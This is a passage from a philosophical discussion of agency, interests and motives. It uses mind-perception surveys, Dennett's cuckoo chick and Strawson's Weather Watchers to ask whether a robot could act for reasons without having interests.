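- *Agency* covered seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought, and accounted for 8%.

The baby scored high on experience and low on agency. God scored very high on agency and low on experience, and the robot was rated as having some agency but hardly any experience. People can evidently think of something as planning and choosing without thinking that it feels much.

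This may support opponents of the interest requirement less than it first seems to, because the survey grouped desire under experience, with hunger and pain. If wanting belongs with feeling, the robot's agency in this sense may consist of planning and self-control without any desires. God is also a doubtful example of an agent without concern, because many believers think that God loves people, even if God never feels hunger.

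The wording of a question can also change the result. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people accepted sentences in which a company *wants* or *intends* something, but not sentences in which it *feels* upset or joyful. Dung points to research showing that people's judgements about the minds of machines also depend on superficial features such as physical appearance, and he gives more weight to how philosophers and scientists use the word "agency".

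These studies show which cues make people attribute minds and which attributions tend to go together. But whether a robot has motives depends on the robot, so even if everyone agreed that it had motives but no interests, they could be wrong about either, as Heider and Simmel's viewers would have been if they had taken their stories literally. Philosophers' judgements about thermostats and chess programs may depend on similar cues, so neither side should put too much weight on what seems obvious about an unfamiliar machine.

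### Interests without reasons

Some things have interests but can't act for reasons. The oak is an example on a biological account of interests. A newborn baby is a better one, because it has interests on a sentience account too. When a hungry newborn cries, food is in its interest and hunger causes the crying, but in its first days it presumably isn't crying in order to get fed.

An animal can do something elaborate that serves its interests without having a reason for doing it. Dennett describes a cuckoo chick that hatches in another bird's nest and rolls the other eggs over the edge. The chick benefits because it no longer has to share the food its foster parents bring. There is a reason why cuckoos evolved to do this, but the chick surely has no idea what it is.

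Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the purest case. They are imaginary creatures who can't act but can be pleased or displeased by what happens, so they might hope for sunshine although they can do nothing about it. Wilcox accepts that such desires couldn't form motivating reasons, but he thinks that real sentient beings always have some desires that move them, such as those for food and water. He would also say that a person with locked-in syndrome is still an agent, because she can do things in her mind, like working out a sum or trying to remember a friend's birthday. The Weather Watchers would have to be incapable of these mental actions too.

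These examples show that adding an interest to a cause isn't enough to produce a motive, though they don't refute the interest requirement. Suppose a Weather Watcher's disappointment at the rain slightly lowers its temperature. Something matters to it, and its concern affects its body, but it doesn't cool down for a reason, because there is no connection between the outcome it hopes for and anything it could do to bring that outcome about. The robot at the junction has that connection, whether or not it cares about reaching the far room.
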